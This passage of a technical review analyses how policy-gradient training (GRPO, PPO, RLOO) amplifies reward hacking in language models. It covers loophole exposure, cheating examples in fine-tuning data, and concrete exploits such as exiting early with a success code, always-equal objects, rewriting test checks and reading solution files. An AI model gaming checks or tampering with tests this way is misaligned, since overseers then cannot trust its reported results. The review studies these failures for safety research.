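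A toy problem shows the size of the effect. An episode consists of 1,000 independent choices between left and right, each starting at 50%, and only the first choice affects the reward. Left earns 1 and right earns 0. If the update subtracts the average reward of 0.5, every rollout moves the first logit by 0.25 in the right direction. But it also moves each of the other 999 logits by 0.25, up or down at random. The combined random movement is about 32 times as large as the useful movement. Averaging over n rollouts shrinks the random movement by a factor of √n, so each training step needs about 1,000 rollouts for the useful movement to be as large as the random movement. With only ten choices per episode, about ten rollouts would be enough.

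The average that the update subtracts is called a *baseline*. Without it, the toy problem would need about 2,000 rollouts instead of 1,000. But most of the noise remains, because all 1,000 choices in a rollout still share one advantage.

A learned *value function*, such as PPO's critic, can separate them, because each choice's advantage is the change in predicted reward after that choice. In the toy problem, a perfect value function would predict 0.5 at the start and either 1 or 0 after the first choice. The first choice would get an advantage of plus or minus 0.5 and all the others would get zero, which would eliminate the noise.

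Real critics are far from perfect. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network barely beat chance at ranking candidate steps in mathematical reasoning. It replaced the network's predictions with the average score of fresh continuations sampled from each intermediate point, and this consistently outperformed PPO. *TPPO* (2026) instead tries to train a better value function, which would make the extra continuations unnecessary.

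According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the group averages that GRPO and RLOO use instead of a critic can work for single responses but become inaccurate when an agent uses tools over many turns. Li, Xu and colleagues propose giving each token position its own baseline, an average of the group's rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients so far. With four responses per prompt, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. So ordinary runs are held back partly by noise that a better baseline would remove.

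### Group normalisation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For a pass/fail reward with k accepted rollouts out of G, each accepted rollout gets the advantage

A = √( (G − 1)(G − k) / (G k) )

The advantages of the rejected rollouts are negative and make the total zero. For a group of eight:

| Accepted rollouts | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Size of the prompt's update |
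|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

(Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and 1.00 in place of 2.47 and 0.94.)

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a prompt's update equals the number in the last column times the difference between the average gradient directions of the accepted and rejected rollouts. A lone success receives the largest advantage of any accepted rollout, but a prompt has the most influence when its group splits evenly. A prompt with one success in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt with the division, and would get 44% without it.

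Bay and Yearick estimated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts are unanimous and so produce no update. Larger groups help, but getting 95% of the update that a group of unlimited size would give takes 11 rollouts for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and 69 for one with a 5% pass rate.

The formula depends only on which rollouts the checker accepts. If only one rollout passes on a hard prompt, it gets an advantage of 2.47 whether it solved the problem honestly or tampered. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard prompts early in training and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones, and exploitation took hold only on the hard prompts.

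A loophole can also persist when every rollout exploits it. If all eight rollouts tamper with the tests and pass, they get the same score, so their advantages are zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy back towards honest work.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, which matters when honest work earns partial credit. If seven rollouts of the coding agent earn 0.8 for honest work and one earns 1.0 for tampering, subtracting the mean gives the tampering rollout an advantage of only 0.175. The division raises this to 2.47 and gives each honest rollout −0.35. These values would be the same if tampering scored 0.81. Under exact gradients, tampering took about 290,000 steps to overtake honest work, partly because its advantage was only 0.2 by then. Group normalisation would probably shorten that delay considerably, though this has not been tested directly.

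### Updates that don't follow the stated objective

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with a pass/fail reward and large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of that of the pass rate p. This function rises whenever p rises, so on a single prompt both have the same optimum. With many prompts it changes how much weight each one gets, but a network able to solve them all would still reach the same best policy.

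The change matters more when the same answer can be right one time and wrong another. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance outcomes. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division gave well-calibrated predictions.

A more serious departure is that common implementations leave out the factor of γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, that multiplies the term for step t in the true gradient of the discounted reward. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. If an update is the gradient of a smooth function, the rate at which its first component changes with the second parameter equals the rate at which its second component changes with the first. The proof gives a problem with two decisions in which these rates differ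 at every setting of the parameters when γ is below 1.

They also construct a problem in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses between actions A and B, and must choose A with the same probability in every state. At the start, A earns 1 and B earns −1. In the next state, A earns −2 and later brings 100, while B earns 2 and later brings −100. With γ = 0, the update uses only immediate rewards. Choosing A over B gains 2 in the first state but loses 4 in the second, so the update pushes the agent towards B everywhere. The agent ends up with a total of −99, although always choosing A would earn 99. The true gradient for γ = 0 excludes the second state, so following it would lead the agent to choose A.

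All eight policy-gradient algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed, including PPO, omit the factor. Such methods still work well in practice, and nobody has fully explained why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. The problem disappears when γ = 1 or an episode has only one step, so it doesn't arise when training treats a whole response as one action with one score, as GRPO does.

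Random rewards can be used to test training methods for language models. If the score is decided by a coin toss, all policies are equally good and the true gradient is zero, so performance should stay flat on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a regression-based method, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model in one run and made it worse in another. The researchers attribute the drift to *clipping*, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and to normalisation.

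They found a more consistent bias in a problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. This kind of bias would favour common loopholes over rare ones. It is unclear how much it matters when the reward is informative, since the real signal may outweigh it.

### Short exploits and long solutions

Solving a task as intended often takes many steps, while an exploit may take only one. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks with n subproblems, each of which the policy solves with probability p. If the policy earns a reward only for solving all of them, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). With p = 0.9, this factor is 0.59 for 10 subproblems, 0.07 for 50 and 0.005 for 100.

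The factor is the square root of the chance of solving everything. A one-step exploit as rare as full success would have an equally weak signal, but the exploit doesn't become rarer as the task gets longer. If the policy tampers in 5% of rollouts, the factor for tampering is about 0.22, which is three times the factor for solving all 50 subproblems and over 40 times the factor for solving all 100. Longer tasks should therefore favour exploits that take a fixed number of steps.

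Very short exploits may have another advantage because they contain few irrelevant tokens. When a response consists only of "Thought process:", nearly the whole update strengthens the exploit. An agent that tampers with the tests after a long honest attempt lacks this advantage, because the reward also reinforces the honest attempt. Both arguments are inferences from the theory, and testing them directly would require measuring the noise separately for exploits and honest solutions.

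Related evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites recent arguments that an agent's choice of exploit depends on how complex the exploit is compared with honest work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that refining credit assignment in simple grid worlds left reward hacking intact. This is unsurprising if the loophole scores higher, because more accurate credit assignment then identifies it more accurately.

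### Rewards for intermediate steps

Scoring individual steps supplies more information, but each new score is another proxy. Verma describes web agents that received a reward for each useful step and learned to fill in form fields forever without submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but an agent that always fails at first receives no reward, which brings back the original problem. Verma's compromise rewards progress that a program can confirm from the state of the website, and rewards extras such as efficiency only if the agent reaches the goal.

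Learned judges of reasoning steps have similar flaws. In *ScalePRM* (2025), averaging step scores into the reward led models to produce more and more steps, because the judge missed most of the errors in long solutions. In *Stop Summation* (2025), by contrast, a baseline penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to put everything into one step, which defeated the purpose of judging steps separately.

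Fu, Frans and colleagues avoid some of these problems by rewarding each intermediate result only once. They list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward each segment of a rollout for the number of new ones it reaches. These rewards add up to the total number of results reached. A rollout that reaches a later result also gets credit for the earlier ones it depends on, even if it took another route, so reaching the final answer always earns the maximum total reward. They prove that if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies are the same as with a single reward at the end.

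The method helped most on long tasks. On generated mathematics problems, Fu, Frans and colleagues compared success rates after equal amounts of training:

| Length of the problem | Reward for the final answer only | Reward for the logical consistency of each segment | Reward for new intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 33% | 65% |
| 16 | 8% | 8% | 42% |
| 24 | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The method preserves the best policies, including any that exploit a loophole. If the final check accepts tampering, the rule that gives credit for skipped steps would reward a tampering agent for all the work it skipped. The method also needs a judge to decide which results a rollout has reached, and a policy might learn to fool that judge. Fu, Frans and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

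*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested partial credit in a coding environment with a loophole. One reward gave credit only for passing all the tests, and the other gave credit for the share passed. Models discovered the first exploit at about the same time under both rewards, and the final level of hacking was also about the same. Exploitation took slightly longer to spread with partial credit, though the difference was not statistically significant. The first 50 exploits also received a lower average advantage with partial credit, probably because it had raised the average reward they were compared with. The same mechanism delayed tampering in the three-response example, but there it multiplied the delay by about 500.

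## Which loopholes policy-gradient training finds

Training can reinforce a loophole only if the policy samples it and the grader accepts it. A list of the grader's flaws therefore isn't enough to predict which ones a policy will exploit, because sampling depends on the initial policy. Several experiments from 2026 measured or varied both sampling and acceptance. They suggest that training seldom finds loopholes the initial policy almost never tries, but that a small amount of prior training can be enough to make the policy try a loophole often enough for training to find it.

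### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known patterns that language-model judges sometimes accept in place of an answer to a mathematics problem, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy's only reward was a score of 1 or 0 from a judge that compared its answer with a reference answer.

Before training, the researchers measured two rates for each pattern. One was how often the policy produced it, estimated from 4,000 samples. The other was how often the judge accepted it, tested on 471 problems. The product of the two rates is the pattern's *exposure*. With N responses per training step, the policy should at first collect about

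N × (production rate) × (acceptance rate)

rewards per step from the pattern. With 256 rollouts per step, tampering in the three-response coding example would start at 256 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.26 rewards per step.

On its own, the policy followed one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives less than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge accepts every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short round of SFT, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages among the patterns from one starting policy to the next, so a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another with the same judge. This separates the policy's influence from the judge's.

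The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three control runs without added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of the policy's test responses that showed the pattern and were accepted despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in two. In five, it had neither.

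Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. The added patterns also replaced about a quarter of the SFT examples, which is far more than a real dataset would contain. Six further runs therefore used just two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, chosen so that either the production rate or the acceptance rate pointed to the wrong pattern. Exposure identified the first exploit in all six. Two of these runs went as follows:

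| Run and pattern | Production rate | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Onset of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Run 1: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Run 2: assurance that the answer is correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| Run 2: fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none in 300 steps |

Onset also came sooner in proportion to exposure. For the first exploits in the main runs, the onset step was roughly

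t = 281 / x^1.03

where x is the expected number of rewards per step. This gives step 138 for x = 2 and step 67 for x = 4. The likely reason is that a takeover needs a few hundred rewards, which a more exposed pattern collects faster. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time of their onset.

No pattern with an expected rate below 1.92 rewards per step took hold in the main runs. A pattern at the natural rate of 0.03 would need more than 10,000 steps to take hold according to the formula, though the formula may not apply so far outside the measured range. A pattern that rare might also become rarer before it collected enough rewards. This fits Shang and colleagues' proof that a rare enough error in the reward is harmless for a limited time.

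Exposure helps explain how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One of the seven judges was a fine-tuned version of another. It judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

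When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern with a rule and repeated the run, the policy exploited a different pattern with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

The larger advantage of an accepted exploit on hard prompts only partly explains why exploitation took hold there and not on easy ones. An exploit must also score above average for training to reinforce it. The exploitable judges accepted far more of the responses to easy prompts, so a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate is well above average on hard prompts but slightly below average on easy ones, where training should make it rarer. On easy prompts, even patterns with an expected 9.4 rewards per step did not take hold. Weighting a pattern's production rate by its expected advantage separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, which weights it by the acceptance rate.

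### When a second loophole displaces the first

In the first run in the table, "Thought process:" took hold 10 steps after the first exploit, "{", and had replaced it by step 300. Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit take hold in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

The comparison with the average also explains this. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns score well above average, and the one sampled more often collects more rewards. Once "{" fills most of each group, the average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate of about 69%. After that, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain, such as "Thought process:" at 86%, and only if the policy still samples it. In another run, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first exploit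 remained.

So exposure predicts where exploitation begins but not where a long run ends. The later takeovers resemble the second phase of the coding example, in which tampering overtakes honest work long after honest work became the norm. They suggest that a policy that has settled on a mediocre response may still shift to a better-scoring exploit, as long as it samples that exploit now and then.

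### Cheating examples in the training data

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns on purpose, but in another experiment a similar amount of cheating got into the data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of numbers and a target, and asked for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The model could edit both the file that defined the problem and the file that checked the answer, so it could solve the problem, change the target, or make the check always pass. Training rewarded a passing check and correct formatting. The researchers separately recorded whether the expression solved the original problem.

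They first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to exploit the loophole, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. All eight could have used the loophole, and it earned the same reward as solving the problem honestly, so the difference must have come from the models or from chance in sampling.

Then, before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only the solutions that passed the check, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. About 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples, showed cheating.

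After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat when trained directly, cheated in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak. The rate stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating examples and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried. The reward and the loophole were unchanged, so the few cheating examples determined whether this model learned to cheat.

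The examples also seem to have determined how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models differ, so the examples may not be the only reason. But we would expect this pattern if training amplifies whichever exploit the policy already produces.

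In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the SFT dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating:

| Model | Cheating after RL, 5% dose | Cheating after RL, 10% and 20% doses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80%, later onset | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45% to 52% |

The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B did not learn to cheat with about 190 such examples among 15,600, but it did with 100 among 2,000. This fits the exposure account, in which the effect depends on how often the policy produces the behaviour. Exposure does not explain why cheating plateaued at a lower level in the two Qwen models. They may have become good enough at honest solutions that cheating no longer scored much above average.

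### When hacks outgrow correct answers

Exposure describes the start of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for what happens next. The paper assumes a grader that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which it calls hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of those accepted responses that are hacks. The expected reward is p, regardless of q. Training still changes q, because the update affects correct responses and hacks differently.

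Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the average directions in weight space that make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. With exact gradients, the odds of a hack among accepted responses change at the rate

d/dt log( q/(1 − q) ) = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Its first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the push from rejected towards correct responses also moves the policy from correct responses towards hacks, and negative if that push favours correct responses over hacks. The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative, and it grows with q because hacks make up more of the rewarded samples as they become more common.

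With one response of each kind and a separate logit for each, the leakage is −1 and the bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks make up more than half of the accepted responses. As in the example with complete repairs and tampering, the more common of two equally rewarded responses gains on the other. In a real network, shared weights can move that threshold. If the leakage is −0.2 and the bias is still 2q, hacks gain once they exceed a tenth of accepted responses. If the leakage is positive, they gain from any starting share.

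*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence of something like leakage. The experiments biased each rubric-based judge towards an irrelevant feature. Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began sooner for features that, early in training, tended to occur in responses that did the task. Rewarding those responses would then have strengthened the irrelevant feature too.

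Moya and colleagues tested their condition on simple one-step choice problems. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits of the answer, and every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they used SFT to train the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacks became far more common than correct responses even though the SFT data contained equal shares of both, possibly because copying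 a hint works the same way on every prompt and is easier for a small model than applying the rules.

The grader's feedback alone isn't enough to tell whether an accepted response is correct or a hack. A complete record of a training run's prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients would be identical if all the accepted responses were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no method based on this record alone can detect hacks, identify them, or guarantee to reduce them without also losing correct responses. The proof assumes no other knowledge about correctness, such as that of someone who reads a program and notices that it stops before the tests run.

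A modest amount of outside knowledge can be enough to push the policy away from hacks. Moya and colleagues did this by checking a quarter of the accepted responses for correctness, and the digit model reached 95.2% correctness. Measuring exposure also requires outside knowledge, because someone must recognise a pattern as a hack before counting it.

### Onset depends on more than the initial rate

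In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report results that seem to contradict the exposure account. They collected 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In the main set-up, the prompt mentioned but didn't show the function that would test the solution, so a model could write its own lenient version and pass. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks.

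A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach that point. Policies with the same initial rate reached it at different times, depending on the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt and the order of the problems. Even with identical settings, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by about 24% on average.

These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who ranked loopholes within a single run. All the loopholes in that run shared the same problems, learning rate and batch size, whereas these conditions varied across the runs that Deng and colleagues compared. The two groups also measured onset differently. One measure was a gain of five percentage points, which is an early sign of exploitation. The other was reaching half of all rollouts, which also depends on how the behaviour spreads afterwards. The initial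 hacking rate is also not the same as exposure, because Deng and colleagues also counted attempted hacks that failed.

Some of Deng and colleagues' results even support the exposure account. Using more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier, as expected if rare hacks then turn up more often in each step. Starting with easy problems tended to have the same effect. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Lyu and colleagues likewise found exploitation only on hard prompts.

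How hacking spreads across problems is harder to capture with a single rate. In a second set-up, models could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, wrong algorithms that happened to pass these tests were fairly common, while programs with hard-coded outputs were much rarer. Yet hard-coding became the dominant behaviour. This makes sense if a wrong algorithm for one problem is useless for the next, while hard-coding the expected outputs works for all of them. Measuring exposure separately for each problem would not show this difference.

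SimHack is a simulator designed to account for such effects. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response. It learns from real runs how an outcome on one problem changes those probabilities on the others. After fitting it to 10 runs of the smaller model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for the larger model under eight settings, with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose the order of the problems. In real training, hacks took 97% longer on average to dominate with the chosen orders than with four ordinary ones. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should treat hacking as a matter of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

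### What raises exposure in capable models

The control runs of Lyu and colleagues used a small model that almost never produced the exploits. More capable models may exploit loopholes much more often from the start. For example, o4-mini cheated unprompted in about 1.2% of its Countdown solutions. If a policy began reinforcement learning at that rate, with 256 rollouts per step and a check that accepted every cheat, it would receive about three rewards per step for cheating, more than the 1.92 at which exploits began to take hold in the experiments with judges. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and models differ and OpenAI had already trained o4-mini with reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a capable model may learn to exploit a loophole without planted examples.

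A model can reach such a rate if it already knows about exploits. Pretraining data contain plenty of documentation and discussions of testing software, which describe how tests start, stop and report their results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described exploits to a model, either in the system prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to those exploits. One exploit ended the program with a success code before any test could fail. Another returned an object that counts as equal to everything, and a third changed the settings of the test software so that it reported failures as passes.

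The model learned to hack and then also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by sabotaging safety research. This is strong evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a model that already has information about an exploit, but weaker evidence about whether the model would have found the exploit unaided.

Researchers elsewhere have repeated the design with open models, as in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. Hacking emerged in all four, whether they learned about the exploits from the prompt or from documents. Prompts that described the exploits but forbade their use delayed and reduced hacking without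 preventing it.

After training on the documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the test settings. Either exploit could earn a passing result, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference. The models probably differed in how likely they were to produce each exploit at the start.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that honest solutions could not pass. Some runs never learned to hack, even though the system prompt hinted at the exploits. When they trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The documents conveyed both knowledge of reward hacking and approval of it, so the experiment doesn't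 show which mattered more.

Knowing how to exploit a loophole may not be enough if the model isn't inclined to try. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The dataset had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the slow learning. Asking a model to look for exploits directly raises the rate at which it produces them.

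An agent can also search for a loophole within a single episode, without any change to its weights. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models text games and a simulated file system. In some games a file contained the solution, and in others the game's source code had an exploitable bug. A program recorded whether the model used either. Three models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and could remember the earlier games. They often played several games before first reading the solution file, but once a model had read it, it almost always read it again.

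This kind of search can greatly increase the chance that an agent tries an exploit. An agent with a 2% chance of trying one in each attempt has an 18% chance of trying it at least once in ten attempts. If the exploit works and the agent keeps using it, the final reward reinforces the whole episode, including the discovery. Later rollouts may then use the exploit from the start. Roth and colleagues didn't train their models, so this last step is an inference, but it follows from how the policy gradient treats any successful episode.

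When Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two puzzles harder in similar ways, most of the five models they tested hacked more often. Reinforcement learning could therefore favour loopholes more on hard tasks, both because the policy tries them more often and because each accepted exploit earns a larger advantage.

The models' reasoning suggests that some of this behaviour was deliberate. In several examples, a model acknowledged the rules and rejected the honest approach before using the exploit. A model that can work out what the grader will accept doesn't have to find an exploit by chance. But the ordinary prompts did not say whether the model could read other files, and Roth and colleagues point out that a model might open one out of curiosity. Forbidding hacks reduced the rate of hacking but did not eliminate it.

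Policy-gradient training thus searches close to the model's initial behavior, but that may be enough to find a loophole. The small model in the control runs would have had to change its behavior a lot to exploit its judge's flaws. A model that knows how test software works, has learned from a few examples of another model cheating, or can try several approaches in one episode may already cheat occasionally, and would then only need to do so more often.

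Designers can look for such behaviour by sampling from the model before training. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its production rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, or at most 0.19 rewards per step at 256 responses per step. Samples of this size revealed every pattern that later won in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, but these were all among 14 known patterns that simple rules could detect. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Their exploits may appear in the samples without anyone recognising them.

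## Loopholes in supervised training, and direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

Every exploit described so far worked because a grader scored what the policy produced. Supervised training on a fixed dataset has no grader, and nothing the model generates enters the loss. A coding agent can't lower its SFT loss by tampering with the tests, because the loss doesn't depend on test results.

The closest thing to a loophole in supervised training is a way of predicting the examples without learning the task. The model can also copy cheating that is already in the data, or extend it to new situations.

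### The case that imitation is safer

Some alignment researchers argue that supervised training has no reward to game. A simple program measures the distance between the model's output and a stored label, and nothing else processes the output during training. The model also doesn't explore, so it can't find a flaw in that program by chance. On this view, the closest analogue of reward hacking is overfitting, which is fairly harmless by comparison.

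The argument depends on the labels being fixed. Suppose instead that an agent acted in the world and earned a reward whenever it did what a human labeller chose to do in the same situation. It could then raise its reward by making the labeller more predictable. This is reinforcement learning with a reward that the agent can influence, even if its designers call it imitation.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a narrower claim, that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few who did would accept extinction. A learner that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation, while an advanced learner should imitate well. They then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, which they draw from Yudkowsky, Christiano, Krueger, Branwen,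 and Hubinger and colleagues:

| Argument for danger | Reply |
|---|---|
| Good prediction needs a goal-directed part that decides what to think about, and that part would seize resources in order to predict better | Its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to model such effects |
| The predictor might explain its data as a broadcast by intelligent beings, who could later insert harmful "mistakes" | The same data have a simpler explanation without the beings |
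| "Achieve X optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would" | Humans never act optimally in the sense of taking over the world to make sure of X, and the predictor has to fit all the data |
| The model might take itself to be writing the origin story of a superintelligence, and continue the story | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the imitated story contains no working plan |
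| Simulating human planning requires a planner, which would discover that control over humans serves its ends | The planner only outputs a plan, and nothing in the argument shows that anything would carry it out |
| A hidden agent might imitate well during training to protect its goals, and act on them later | During training it does nothing except approve the imitation, so updates to the weights would tend to replace it with something more useful |

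The last reply is the least certain. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture, which nobody knows for future systems.

Their main argument also requires that humans supply the demonstrations. Language model developers often fine-tune on responses written by other models, as in the Countdown experiment, where the solutions came from o4-mini. A perfect imitator of o4-mini would cheat whenever o4-mini cheats, even if a person would not. Even with human data, the argument only addresses extinction. The model could still fail in smaller ways, since people also cut corners.

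### Shortcuts, bad examples and what they teach

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but that the designers didn't intend the model to use. Suppose that a classifier has to recognise cows, and that 95% of the training photographs with grass in them show a cow. If the classifier looks only at the grass, the lowest loss it can reach on these photographs is about 0.20 nats. The remaining 5% keep producing gradients that push it towards a better feature, such as the animal's shape, or towards memorising the exceptions. If every photograph with grass shows a cow, and no other photograph does, the shortcut can bring the loss as close to zero as the right feature can. The gradients then shrink, and nothing in the training data pushes the classifier to stop relying on grass.

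A loss close to its floor therefore doesn't rule out this kind of loophole. It shows that training has stopped finding better predictions, which helps only if the model has already learned the intended ones.

Bad demonstrations are a more direct problem, because the model lowers its loss by reproducing them. A model that matched the Countdown data exactly would cheat about 1.2% of the time. Nothing in the supervised objective pushes the model above that rate, whereas reinforcement learning pushed some of Khalifa and colleagues' models far above it.

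On new tasks, though, fine-tuned models can cheat in ways their training examples didn't contain. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on many low-stakes exploits led to exploitation in new settings and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. EleutherAI measured exploitation in new settings by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen had evidently learned how to cheat without becoming much more likely to do so unprompted. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

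Fine-tuning a model on data with every exploit removed can still make it hack more. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and co-authors had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems, each with one incorrect test, under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They kept only the solutions that did not hack and fine-tuned models on them with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before it, hacked less, but every model hacked more than it did after ordinary training on non-hacking solutions.

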